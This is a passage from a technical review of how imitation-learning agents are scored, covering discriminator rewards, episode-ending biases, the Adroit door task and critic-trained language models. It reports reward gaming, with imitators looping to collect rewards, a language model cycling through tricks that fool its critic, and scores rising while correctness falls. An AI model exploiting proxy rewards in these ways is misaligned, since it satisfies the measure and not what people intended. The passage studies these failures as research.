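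These limits affect how to read one of the study's main results. The best reward to train on was $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ with machine-made demonstrations, but $-\ln(1-D)$ did better with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect that $-\ln(1-D)$ suits human data because, in theory, its penalty for behaviour the demonstrator never showed is finite, whereas the other reward penalises such behaviour without limit. They may well be right, but an imitator with more freedom to depart from the demonstrator also has more freedom to open the door early and keep it wide open, and both count as better imitation when measured by environment return. So $-\ln(1-D)$ could have done better by collecting more bonuses, without producing policies any closer to what people wanted. Comparing the two rewards by success rate, or by return up to task completion, would help to separate these explanations.

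### Return in recent papers

Return is still the usual measure in imitation research, and in many papers the choice is sound. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) plots return on eight simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from a trained expert policy. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the environment reward the "ground-truth" reward when they examine how their learned reward differs from it. The name is accurate for a demonstrator trained on that reward, but using it for a human demonstrator would assume that the person's goal matches the environment's reward, which is what an evaluator needs to find out.

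Some papers treat beating the demonstrations as a success in itself. *SD2AIL* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports best returns of 5,345, 3,441 and 5,885 on three simulated walking and running tasks, against 4,228, 3,402 and 4,663 for the demonstrations. Two of these are about 26% higher and one is 1% higher. The paper describes the demonstrations as human, which would make the 26% margins evidence only that the imitator departed from the demonstrators' behavior. In work on such tasks, however, the demonstrators are usually programs trained on the environment reward, and a higher return would then be an improvement by the demonstrator's own goal.

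Scoring imitators by environment return causes the most trouble on the Adroit tasks, because both human and machine-made recordings exist for them. *OGPO* (2026) pretrains policies on expert demonstrations and, "following prior work", evaluates them on the door and hammer tasks by normalised return on a scale of 0 to 100. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) also reports normalised scores on the door, hammer and pen tasks. Its training data for these tasks mix human recordings with recordings of a cloned policy, and it adds a single expert episode as the example to imitate.

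Normalised scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same task. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) gives the formula used with D4RL, the collection of datasets from which Orsini and colleagues took their Adroit recordings. The formula has the same form as the one above but divides by the return of a fixed reference expert, and the paper treats a score of 100 as expert-level performance. If the trained program is the reference on the door task, the human recordings score 29, and the best policy trained on them scores 108, compared with 3.73 on Orsini and colleagues' scale. A policy that copied the people perfectly would also score 29, which a reader might mistake for near failure.

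Other recent work uses success rates for at least some of its tests. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) takes its main demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning policy, but for a block-stacking test with human demonstrations it reports success rates of 60% for its own method and 45% for behavioural cloning. *Going with the Flow* (2026) counts an attempt at the Adroit door as successful if the hinge passes 1.35 radians within the time limit. This removes the extra credit for speed and for holding the door, so a policy can no longer make up for failed attempts with very fast ones. But the threshold still has to suit the demonstrator. Imitator B succeeds by this test, while imitator A and the person it copied both fail.

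## What a discriminator's output measures

A discriminator compares the imitator with the demonstrator directly, so an evaluator can use one without deciding whether the environment reward matches what the demonstrator wanted. The meaning of its output depends on how often each policy visits a state, and a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

### The best possible discriminator

Let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ be the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the imitator, each scaled to sum to 1 so that they give shares of steps. If training uses equal numbers of samples from both, the discriminator's task is to maximise

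$$\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[\rho_E(s,a)\ln D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\ln\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

An ideal discriminator can choose its output separately for each state and action. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, find the best choice by setting the derivative to zero. This gives $\rho_E/D=\rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and therefore

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

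This formula contains no reward, so $D^*$ measures resemblance to the demonstrator, not quality. A bad habit scores above 0.5 if the demonstrator shows it more often than the imitator does, and an improvement on the demonstrator scores below 0.5.

The score for a given state also changes with the imitator. Suppose the human demonstrations spend 1% of their steps with the door past 1.35 radians. If an imitator never opens the door that far, $D^*$ there is 1. If the imitator also spends 1% of its steps there, $D^*$ is 0.5, and if it spends 42.5% of its steps there, $D^*$ is about 0.023. Scores from discriminators trained against different imitators are therefore on different scales.

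The formula also implies that the ideal output is 0.5 everywhere once imitation is perfect. But outputs near 0.5 don't prove that imitation is perfect, because a discriminator that has learned nothing gives the same output. A simple check is to train a discriminator of the same design against a policy known to be bad. If it can't distinguish that policy from the demonstrator either, an output of 0.5 from this design isn't evidence of good imitation.

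### Recovering a reward from a discriminator

Fu and colleagues call the discriminator in Ho and Ermon's method unsuitable as a reward for this reason. Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), still trains two networks against each other but restricts the form of the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the imitator takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program can calculate this probability, so the discriminator only has to learn $f$. When imitation is perfect, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $f(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. So $f$ still shows which actions the demonstrator prefers, even though $D$ is the same for every action.

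This $f$ has a weakness as a reward, because it scores each action by what the best policy would do in the training environment. If the environment changes, it may reward actions that no longer help. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Adding the terms in $h$ to a reward doesn't change which policy is best, so they can absorb that ambiguity and leave the reward in $g$. If the environment is deterministic and meets a technical condition on its transitions, and the true reward depends only on the state, then $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

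The researchers tested this on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state gave a reward. The version that depends only on the state recovered the true reward, but a version that also depended on the action did not. When the researchers changed how actions led to new states, a policy trained on this second version did only slightly better than acting at random.

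If a person stops pushing the door early to save effort, a reward that depends only on the state cannot capture that reason, because it cannot penalize the action of pushing. It can reproduce the early stop only by making a wide-open door worth less than a door ajar, which may not be what the person thought. The method also assumes that the demonstrator acts almost optimally, with some randomness. The demonstrators in these experiments were programs trained on the true reward.

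A discriminator designed to yield a reward may train worse imitators. Orsini and colleagues found that including $\pi(a\mid s)$ in the discriminator significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with one of their reinforcement-learning algorithms. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced it to recover reusable rewards, which the Orsini study did not measure.

### The door as a discriminator scores it

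The two most common rewards computed from $D$ are $-\ln(1-D)$, from Ho and Ermon's method, and the log-odds $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which AIRL uses.

Suppose most of the demonstrators behave like the person in the earlier example, who stopped at 1.3 radians, but a few push further, so that 1% of all recorded steps are past 1.35. Imitator B, which keeps pushing and then holds the door wide open, spends 85 of its 200 steps there, or 42.5%. For an ideal discriminator that sees only which range the hinge angle is in, the scores are:

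| Hinge angle in radians | Demonstrators' steps | Imitator B's steps | $D$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ | Log-odds | Environment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 63% | 35% | 0.643 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 0.643 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 1.0 to 1.35 | 27% | 17.5% | 0.607 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 10 |
| Above 1.35 | 1% | 42.5% | 0.023 | 0.02 | −3.75 | 20 |

The environment's reward is highest when the door is wide open, but both discriminator rewards are lowest there. They are highest when the door is shut or barely open, because the people spent a larger share of their recordings reaching for the handle than imitator B did. Nobody in this example wanted the door to stay shut. The high score only means that imitator B would look more like the demonstrators if it spent a larger share of its time with the door shut or barely open.

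### What each reward minimises

Training an imitator on one of these rewards reduces a particular distance between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. Several of the distances use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and infinite if $P$ includes something that $Q$ never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence first takes the halfway mixture $m=\tfrac12(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$ and then averages $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\|m)$. Since the mixture includes everything that either policy does, the result can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

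| Reward per step | Divergence | Reward where the demonstrator never goes |
|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | Jensen–Shannon | 0 |
| $h=\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\Vert\,\rho_E)$ | $-\infty$ |
| $-h\,e^{h}$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\Vert\,\rho_\pi)$ | 0 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | Squared Hellinger distance | 0 |
| $D$ | Vincze–Le Cam divergence | 0 |

These correspondences assume an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length. When lengths differ, the sign of the reward alone can push an imitator towards longer or shorter episodes.

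The entry for $-\ln(1-D)$ needs some care when an evaluator uses this reward to score a finished policy. Orsini and colleagues give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which training reduces. Damani and colleagues show that when the discriminator is fitted to the policy being scored, the policy's average reward is $\ln 2-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|m)$, which contains only one of the Jensen–Shannon divergence's two KL terms. The average score is therefore not simply the negative of that divergence.

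The table below gives the average reward per step for the imitators from the earlier example, each with its own ideal discriminator. Imitator A copies the person and then holds the door at 1.3 radians. Imitator C makes the same movements at half speed and runs out of time.

| Policy | Average $-\ln(1-D)$ | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.69 | 0 |
| C, too slow to finish | 0.68 | −0.02 |
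| A, stops at 1.3 radians | 0.63 | −0.24 |
| B, opens the door wide | 0.59 | −1.28 |
| Never opens the door | 0.49 | −0.46 |

Imitator C scores almost as well as an exact match even though it never moves the door as far as the person wanted. This is because it spends about the same share of its time in each of the four ranges as the demonstrators did, and the range is this discriminator's only input. A discriminator that also received the exact angle would distinguish C from the demonstrators more easily.

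The two rewards rank imitator B differently. Under $-\ln(1-D)$, B scores higher than a policy that never opens the door. Under the log-odds, it scores much lower, because each step with the door wide open reduces its total reward by 3.75. The person would surely have preferred B to the other policy.

### Human demonstrations need a weaker discriminator

This difference between the rewards may explain why the best choice in Orsini and colleagues' study depended on whether the demonstrations came from humans or machines. After correcting for differences in episode length, they found that the log-odds performed best on every task with machine-made demonstrations, and $-\ln(1-D)$ fell behind on two of them, a simulated humanoid and the pen task. With human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks, $-\ln(1-D)$ outperformed the log-odds.

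Their explanation is that a bounded penalty suits a demonstrator who cannot be matched exactly, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$. They also note that this divergence is symmetric. It penalises an imitator equally for adding behaviour and for leaving it out, whereas the divergence associated with the log-odds mainly penalises additions.

The numbers for imitator B are equally consistent with this explanation and with the alternative that $-\ln(1-D)$ did better only because it let imitators collect more bonuses.

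Other findings from the study suggest that the discriminator fits human data too closely. The researchers compared several forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training examples. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, which all used machine-made demonstrations. On the same Adroit tasks, it helped more with human demonstrations than with machine-made ones. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and slower learning. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, was among the best regularisers on every task except the two with human data. A training loss called PUGAIL did better on those two. It treats the imitator's samples as unlabelled instead of labelling them all as non-demonstrator behaviour.

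Leaving out the demonstrator's actions helped with human data, but including them helped on most tasks with machine-made data. A discriminator that receives the commands sent to the hand can tell the imitator from the demonstrator at almost every step if they work at different speeds, even when the imitator opens the door well.

All of these changes make the discriminator less able to tell the two apart. They can improve training, but if an evaluator reuses a discriminator from training, its settings may have been chosen to weaken it.

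### Cues that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator uses whatever separates the demonstrators' samples from the imitator's, including idle pauses. If people hold still for 15% of their steps and the imitator for 3%, the ideal $D$ for holding still is 0.83. The reward $-\ln(1-D)$ is then 1.79, compared with 0.69 for behaviour that both show equally often, so the imitator gets more reward by pausing.

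In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that such cues can greatly reduce the reward a policy earns. They used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, with camera images as input. The environment gave one point for each step in which the block was lifted, up to 200, and the researchers used these points only for evaluation. Adversarial imitation scored about 165 points, but only about 30 when they added two blocks that were irrelevant to the task.

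The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations. The imitator's episodes began with the blocks in other positions, so the discriminator could identify them from the first image, whatever the arm did. To test this explanation, the researchers started the imitator's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, which removed this cue, and performance improved considerably.

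They also recorded 25 demonstrations that they kept out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified new human demonstrations as the imitator's. Any evaluator with a few spare recordings can run this test. It would be especially useful for the door task, where Orsini and colleagues trained on only 11 demonstrations and a discriminator could easily memorise details of each.

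Żołna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as the imitator improves. Early in training, the discriminator can identify the arm by its clumsy movements. Once the arm moves as the person did, the remaining differences are mostly irrelevant, and the discriminator has to rely on them.

Their solution uses the first ten images of each episode, before either the person or the arm has done anything useful. Whenever the discriminator can classify these images at least as well as chance, the training objective pushes it to unlearn the difference. With this change, the arm reached about 180 points despite the extra blocks. The method removes only cues visible in the chosen images, so the discriminator could still use pauses halfway through an attempt.

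A very low discriminator score can reflect the recording conditions and not the imitator's behaviour. In *SeMAIL*, a 2023 study of imitation from video, the demonstrator and the imitator performed the same task in front of different moving backgrounds. The discriminator gave the imitator a probability near zero with an earlier method that kept the background, and close to 0.5 with the new method, which filtered the background out.

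### Discriminators for language models

Recent work on language models allows a more direct test of these scores, because a computer can check many answers to mathematics and programming problems. Researchers can train a model to produce answers that a discriminator mistakes for an expert's and then count how many are correct.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models this way on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and DeepMath, a broad collection of mathematics problems. Their discriminator, called a critic, receives an expert answer and a model answer to the same question and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after three kinds of training, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

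| Task and model size | Copying expert answers | Training against the critic | Training on checked correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Training with the critic worked better than copying the demonstrations in every case, but worse than training with checked answers. The critic also raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4% when it picked one of the model's 16 answers to each question through a knockout tournament.

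These tasks suit a discriminator because the expert answers were correct and the critic did not see the expert's reasoning, so resembling the expert largely meant being right. In the door task, however, a policy can resemble the person in many ways without opening the door.

The critic's training also ran into problems that the formula for $D^*$ predicts. When the critic judged one answer at a time, it approached random guessing as the model approached the expert, and its rewards became noisy. The small model's DeepMath accuracy was 36.9% with this critic, compared with 41.3% with the paired version. The model also learned to cycle through tricks that fooled the current critic. Cai and colleagues reduced this by continuing to train the critic on old answers, and accuracy fell to 35.4% when they didn't. They add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training,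 so its score is not a fixed standard.

When an expert's style is easier to recognise than correctness, the discriminator may learn only the style. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 22,000 human corrections to faulty programs. Most corrections changed little of the code. A model trained only against the discriminator made similarly small edits but did not fix more of the programs. When the researchers gave the discriminator's reward only to programs that passed their tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The researchers reason that edit size is visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. In a separate experiment on stories, a discriminator given the full text relied heavily on length, so the length of the model's stories swung widely during training.

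Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expected the same problem and changed the labels. Their positive examples include the model's own solutions that reach the expert's answer, and their negative examples include expert solutions with errors inserted. The network is no longer strictly a discriminator between demonstrator and imitator, because who wrote a solution is now a poor guide to its label. It is therefore more likely to learn what distinguishes good reasoning.

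The learned score sometimes rose while the share of correct answers did not, most often when the discriminator scored every word fragment instead of the whole solution. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model answered 85.8% correctly with a single score per solution, 38.4% with a score for every fragment, and 70.1% by copying the expert. Fanconi and colleagues warn that a fall in the discriminator's accuracy towards 50% is a good sign only if the share of correct answers also rises.

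*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) measures how closely such a score follows correctness. The judge in this study is a stronger language model that does not change during training. It estimates the probability that it wrote a given answer itself, and a smaller model learns to raise that probability. The researchers sorted the smaller model's answers into ten equal groups by this score:

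| Type of problem | Correct in the lowest-scoring group | Correct in the highest-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 31% | 88% |
| School mathematics | 23% | 97% |
| Programming | 6% | 82% |
| Database queries | 4% | 94% |

Training on the score raised accuracy on new problems by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points. To test what affected the score, the researchers took correct answers and either introduced an error or added a harmless line at the start. For all four types of problem, the error changed the score more than the extra line did, about twice as much for common-sense questions and more than seven times as much for database queries. But in the common-sense and mathematics tests, the error was only in the final answer, so the score may have changed because the answer contradicted its explanation.

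When the researchers used a different judge for school mathematics, the share of answers that the judge classified as its own rose from 84.9% to 88.0%, while measured accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. The smaller model had begun to write its final answers in a mathematical notation that the checking program did not accept, so the fall doesn't show that its arithmetic got worse. However, the judge's score didn't reflect the increase in answers that failed the check.

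## How the end of an episode distorts learned scores

Rewards computed from a discriminator differ in sign. The reward $-\ln(1-D)$ is never negative, $\ln D$ is never positive, and the log-odds can be either. If every episode has the same length, the sign doesn't affect which policy scores best, because adding a constant to each step's reward adds the same total to every policy's score. The sign matters when a policy can end its episode early or prolong it, and the sign's effect is unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted.

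When the reward is always positive, every extra step adds to the total, so an imitator gains by prolonging the episode even when the task is to finish. Researchers call this survival bias. When the reward is always negative, every extra step lowers the total, so the imitator gains by ending the episode as soon as it can, through success or failure. This is called termination bias. Both biases arise because most programs stop adding rewards when an episode ends, which is equivalent to giving every later step a reward of zero, lower than any positive reward and higher than any negative one.

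*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* shows how strong the effect can be in a test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The researchers fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the robot received a reward of 0.69 for every step, whatever it did. Without using any demonstrations, it learned to earn an environment return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. An evaluator who saw only that return could easily conclude that the robot had learned from the demonstrator.

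The bias can also depend on which implementation an evaluator uses. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two small tasks to detect it. In both, a policy can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or leave and end the episode. Each step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Two public implementations of Ho and Ermon's method matched the demonstrator on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third did the reverse.

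A related fault affected a program that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The clips all had the same length and the program ignored endings, so every clip earned the same total reward and the comparisons carried no information. The learned reward therefore kept its random starting values. Some runs matched the best policy by luck, and others did no better than chance.

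### A loop that outscores the demonstrator

A small example in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* has three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from start to middle to goal. An imitator goes from start to middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator trained on these two paths gives the following rewards:

| Step | Demonstrator's share of steps | Imitator's share of steps | $D$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ |
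|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards because it uses base-10 logarithms. With a discount of 0.99, the two paths earn

$$\text{loop: } 0.693+0+0.99^2(0.693)+0.99^3(1.099)\approx 2.44$$

$$\text{direct: } 0.693+0.99(1.099)\approx 1.78$$

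The loop earns a higher return than the direct path, even though the discriminator gives no reward for the step back, because that step lets the agent collect the reward for going from start to middle a second time. The direct path would earn more only with a discount factor below about 0.73, far lower than the values researchers normally use.

Starting from a perfect imitator does not help, because further training would pull the policy away from the demonstrator. In that case $D$ is 0.5 for both of the demonstrator's steps, so the direct path earns an imitation return of about 1.38, and adding one loop raises it to about 2.05.

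The same thing happened with human demonstrators. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, people used virtual reality to guide a simulated robot arm to touch a block as quickly as possible, or to push one block next to another. An imitator trained on $-\ln(1-D)$ with 600 demonstrations failed completely, but it succeeded once the researchers corrected for the end of the episode.

Switching to the log-odds allows rewards of either sign but does not always remove the bias. Early in training, when the imitator still performs poorly, $D$ is low and most rewards are negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that imitators commonly learn then to end the episode to avoid further penalties.

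### Rewarding what comes after the end

The correction replaces the automatic zero with a learned reward. It works as follows:

1. When an episode ends, the program adds a step into an artificial absorbing state, and then a step from that state to itself.
2. Every observation gets one extra number, an indicator that is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state. All the other numbers in the absorbing state are 0.
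3. The program does this to both the demonstrations and the imitator's episodes, so the discriminator learns to score the absorbing state like any other.
4. The reinforcement-learning algorithm counts that score as if the imitator stayed in the absorbing state forever.

If $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the learned reward for the absorbing state, the last real step is then worth

$$r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\text{abs}}}{1-\gamma}$$

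In the three-state example with a perfect imitator, $r_{\text{abs}}$ is also 0.693. The direct path now earns 0.693 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 69.3. The loop earns the same except for the zero on the way back, so its total is 68.6, and the demonstrator's direct path correctly scores higher.

The correction also pushes the imitator towards the demonstrator's episode length. Suppose the demonstrations last 99 steps and the imitator's episodes last 199. With one absorbing step added to each episode, the absorbing state makes up 1% of the demonstrator's samples and 0.5% of the imitator's. $D$ is then 2/3 in that state, so the reward for being there rises from 0.69 to 1.10 and the imitator gains by finishing sooner.

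Orsini and colleagues tested the rewards with and without absorbing states. In five of their ten tasks, an episode ends early if a robot falls over or the hand drops the pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. On these tasks, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards without absorbing states, but its advantage disappeared when they were added. They conclude that much of what looked like imitation was due to the bias. With absorbing states, even $\ln D$, which is always negative, was only marginally worse than the log-odds on machine-made demonstrations.

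Methods without a separate discriminator have the same problem. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) examines IQ-Learn, an algorithm that learns the long-term value of each action directly and treats the value of an absorbing state as zero. In the paper's toy task, a point must reach a green area, and entering a red area ends the episode. The demonstrator never enters the red area. IQ-Learn penalised the red area too little and didn't reach the goal consistently, but it solved the task after the researchers gave the absorbing state its proper value. The problem also comes up in applied work. *RAPID* (2025), on fast camera-guided drone flight, uses LS-IQ and treats absorbing states as a separate part of its training method.

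### Endings that mean different things

An absorbing state marks the end of an episode but looks the same after success and failure. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) argue in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that this can hide failures. In the three-state example, suppose the start also has a trapdoor that ends the episode, and the discriminator is the one for a perfect imitator. A policy that takes the trapdoor at once gets 0 for that step and then 0.693 forever, or 68.6 in total, only 1% less than the demonstrator's path. The discriminator would lower the reward for the absorbing state as such failures became common, but the initial difference is small.

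Jena and colleagues compared four options on five small grid worlds, with demonstrations from a trained program. In the first two tasks below, only success ends the episode. In the others, the imitator can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order or touching lava. The table gives success rates:

| Reward | Reach a goal | Fetch a key, then reach a goal | Open the red door out of four | Open red, then blue | Cross a room with lava |
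|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, $-\ln(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, $\ln D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Absorbing states | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, log-odds | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Episode lengths explain much of this. Imitators trained on the positive reward ran until the time limit in every task. On the task with four doors, the negative reward produced shorter episodes than the neutral one but fewer successes, because some imitators took the quickest way to end the episode. With $D$ fixed at 0.5, imitators trained on the negative reward still solved the first task every time and crossed the lava room in 65% of attempts.

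The argument for neutral rewards starts from an idealised discriminator that gives $+R$ for each action the demonstrator would take and $-R$ for any other. An imitator that loops must take at least one action the demonstrator would not, and the penalty cancels the gain. If the penalty were 0, looping forever would score higher than finishing the episode at any discount factor above 0.618. The argument assumes that the demonstrator never loops. A person fumbling with a latch may repeat the same movement several times, and a discriminator would then reward an imitator for doing so.

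The lead over the negative reward is small. Each success rate comes from 60 test episodes across three training runs, so the gaps on the last three tasks are two to seven episodes. The researchers tested their own version of the absorbing-state method, which used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the original, and that change may partly explain its poor results.

### Fixed-length episodes

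The developers of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, advise users to avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. By default, the library won't train discriminator-based methods on tasks whose episodes vary in length. It doesn't check this for behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so can't exploit when an episode ends.

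The developers' main concern is that the rule for ending an episode leaks information about the task. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any always-positive reward teaches the right behaviour. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any always-negative reward works. A learning algorithm needs to discover only the sign of the reward to solve either task. As the developers point out, absorbing states let every algorithm exploit this leak equally well without closing it.

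The developers allow exceptions, for instance when the ending rule is trivial and the behaviour is complex. One example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. The developers ask researchers to disclose the leak in such cases.

Fixed episode lengths are not always practical. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000-step episodes for simulated walking and other control tasks, but let episodes end early in a set of simplified Atari games because fixed lengths made performance much worse. The log-odds reward did slightly better than $-\ln(1-D)$ on the control tasks but did poorly on the games. The researchers suspect that the log-odds reward, which was mostly negative, led the imitator to end its games early.

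They also had a language model search for a better reward. The best formula it found was $0.5\,\sigma(x)(\tanh x+1)$, where $x$ is the log-odds and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. It did better than all the standard rewards on the games. Survival bias may have helped it there, since its values always lie between 0 and 1, but $-\ln(1-D)$ has the same bias and did worse. Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to how little reward the new formula gives near-random behaviour, which they find at a log-odds of around −2. It gives about 0.002 there, compared with 0.13 for $-\ln(1-D)$.

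### When only the demonstrator can stop

Episodes in the Adroit door task have a fixed length, so an imitator cannot gain from the sign of the reward. The sign can still mislead an evaluator who compares an imitator's total reward with the demonstrators'. If $D$ were 0.5 everywhere, an average human recording of 269 steps would collect 186 points from $-\ln(1-D)$, while a 200-step imitator would collect 139. Comparing the average reward per step avoids this problem.

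The harder problem is scoring what the imitator does after the demonstrator would have stopped. The person in the earlier example stopped at step 110, so the recordings contain no data for the imitator's last 90 steps. A learned reward model has to extrapolate from what the person did before stopping. A discriminator has data from those steps, but only from the imitator, so it learns to score those steps low.

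Imitator A, for example, holds the door at 1.3 radians from step 110 to the end, or 45.5% of its episode. The person spent one step there, or 0.9% of their episode. If a discriminator can recognise that exact position, its ideal output there is 0.02, which gives log-odds of −3.9. The score is low only because A stayed there so long, and the person may have been happy for the door to remain where it was.

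The imitator could raise its score in two ways that the person did not ask for. It could close the door and start again, since the discriminator gives high scores to those earlier movements. It could also stretch the person's 110-step movement over 200 steps, which would match the person's share of time in every position.

Absorbing states alone do not fix this. The imitator cannot reach the absorbing state before step 200. If the program counts the time limit as an ending, every policy enters that state at step 200 and receives the same reward afterwards.

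### Three ways to repair the mismatch

One fix gives the imitator a stop action that leads to the absorbing state and labels the end of each demonstration as a use of that action. This assumes that people stopped because they were satisfied, and that the imitator can observe what they based that on. If a person stopped because they gave up, the imitator learns to give up too. Each recording also contains only one stop, so there are few examples to learn from. In the first release of the door data, which probably splits 25 recordings into 50 episodes, about half of the labeled stops would be points where a recording was split, not where the person stopped.

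Another option is to pad each demonstration by repeating its last state until it is as long as the imitator's episode. This assumes that the person wanted everything to stay exactly as it was, for example with the door held at 1.3 radians, when they may not have cared what happened next. The hand must also be able to hold the final state. If the door was still swinging, the padded data show it moving and staying in place at once. Padding to 200 steps doesn't help with recordings that are already longer.

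The evaluator can instead cut the imitator's episodes to the length of the demonstration. This needs no assumption about what the person wanted after stopping, but it treats the person's speed as the right speed. For recordings over 200 steps, the evaluator must also raise the imitator's step limit.

The table shows how each repair changes the average $-\ln(1-D)$ per step. The scores come from an ideal discriminator that receives the hinge angle's range (one of the four) and, for the first repair, whether the episode has stopped. A policy that matches the demonstrator exactly scores 0.69. For the stop action, the stopped state fills the rest of the 200 steps. The unrepaired scores differ slightly from those given earlier because this demonstrator never passes 1.35 radians.

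| Policy | No repair | Stop action | Padding | Cut at step 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, holds the door at 1.3 radians | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B, keeps pushing | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| C, too slow to finish | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Never opens the door | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

None of these four policies uses the stop action. A policy that stopped at step 110, as the person did, would score 0.69, but one that stopped on the first step with the door shut would score 0.39, the same as B. This repair therefore helps only with imitators that have learned when to stop, and the evaluator still has to check what state they leave the door in.

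Padding correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B, since this person would rather have had the door wide open than not open enough. Cutting avoids that mistake, but it gives A and B the same score because they behave identically until step 110, and it gives C the same score as a policy that never opens the door. It also penalizes speed, so an imitator that reached 1.3 radians in 55 steps and held the door there would score 0.63.

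*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) studies how to handle episodes that are cut off during training in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the time limit is part of the task, the paper recommends telling the policy how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience, the algorithm should estimate the reward that would have followed the cut. A Hopper robot trained the second way, in 200-step episodes, went on to hop for at least a million steps.

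In the door task, estimating what would happen after the episode is cut off would bring back the learned score for exactly the steps where the person left no data. Adding the remaining time to the policy's inputs avoids this, but gives the policy no reason to leave the door in a stable position. Pardo and colleagues' Hopper, trained with this input, learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit to gain distance. A hand trained the same way might fling the door to 1.3 radians at the last moment, matching the person's final angle without being able to keep the door there.

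## Inferring a reward from a demonstrator who could stop

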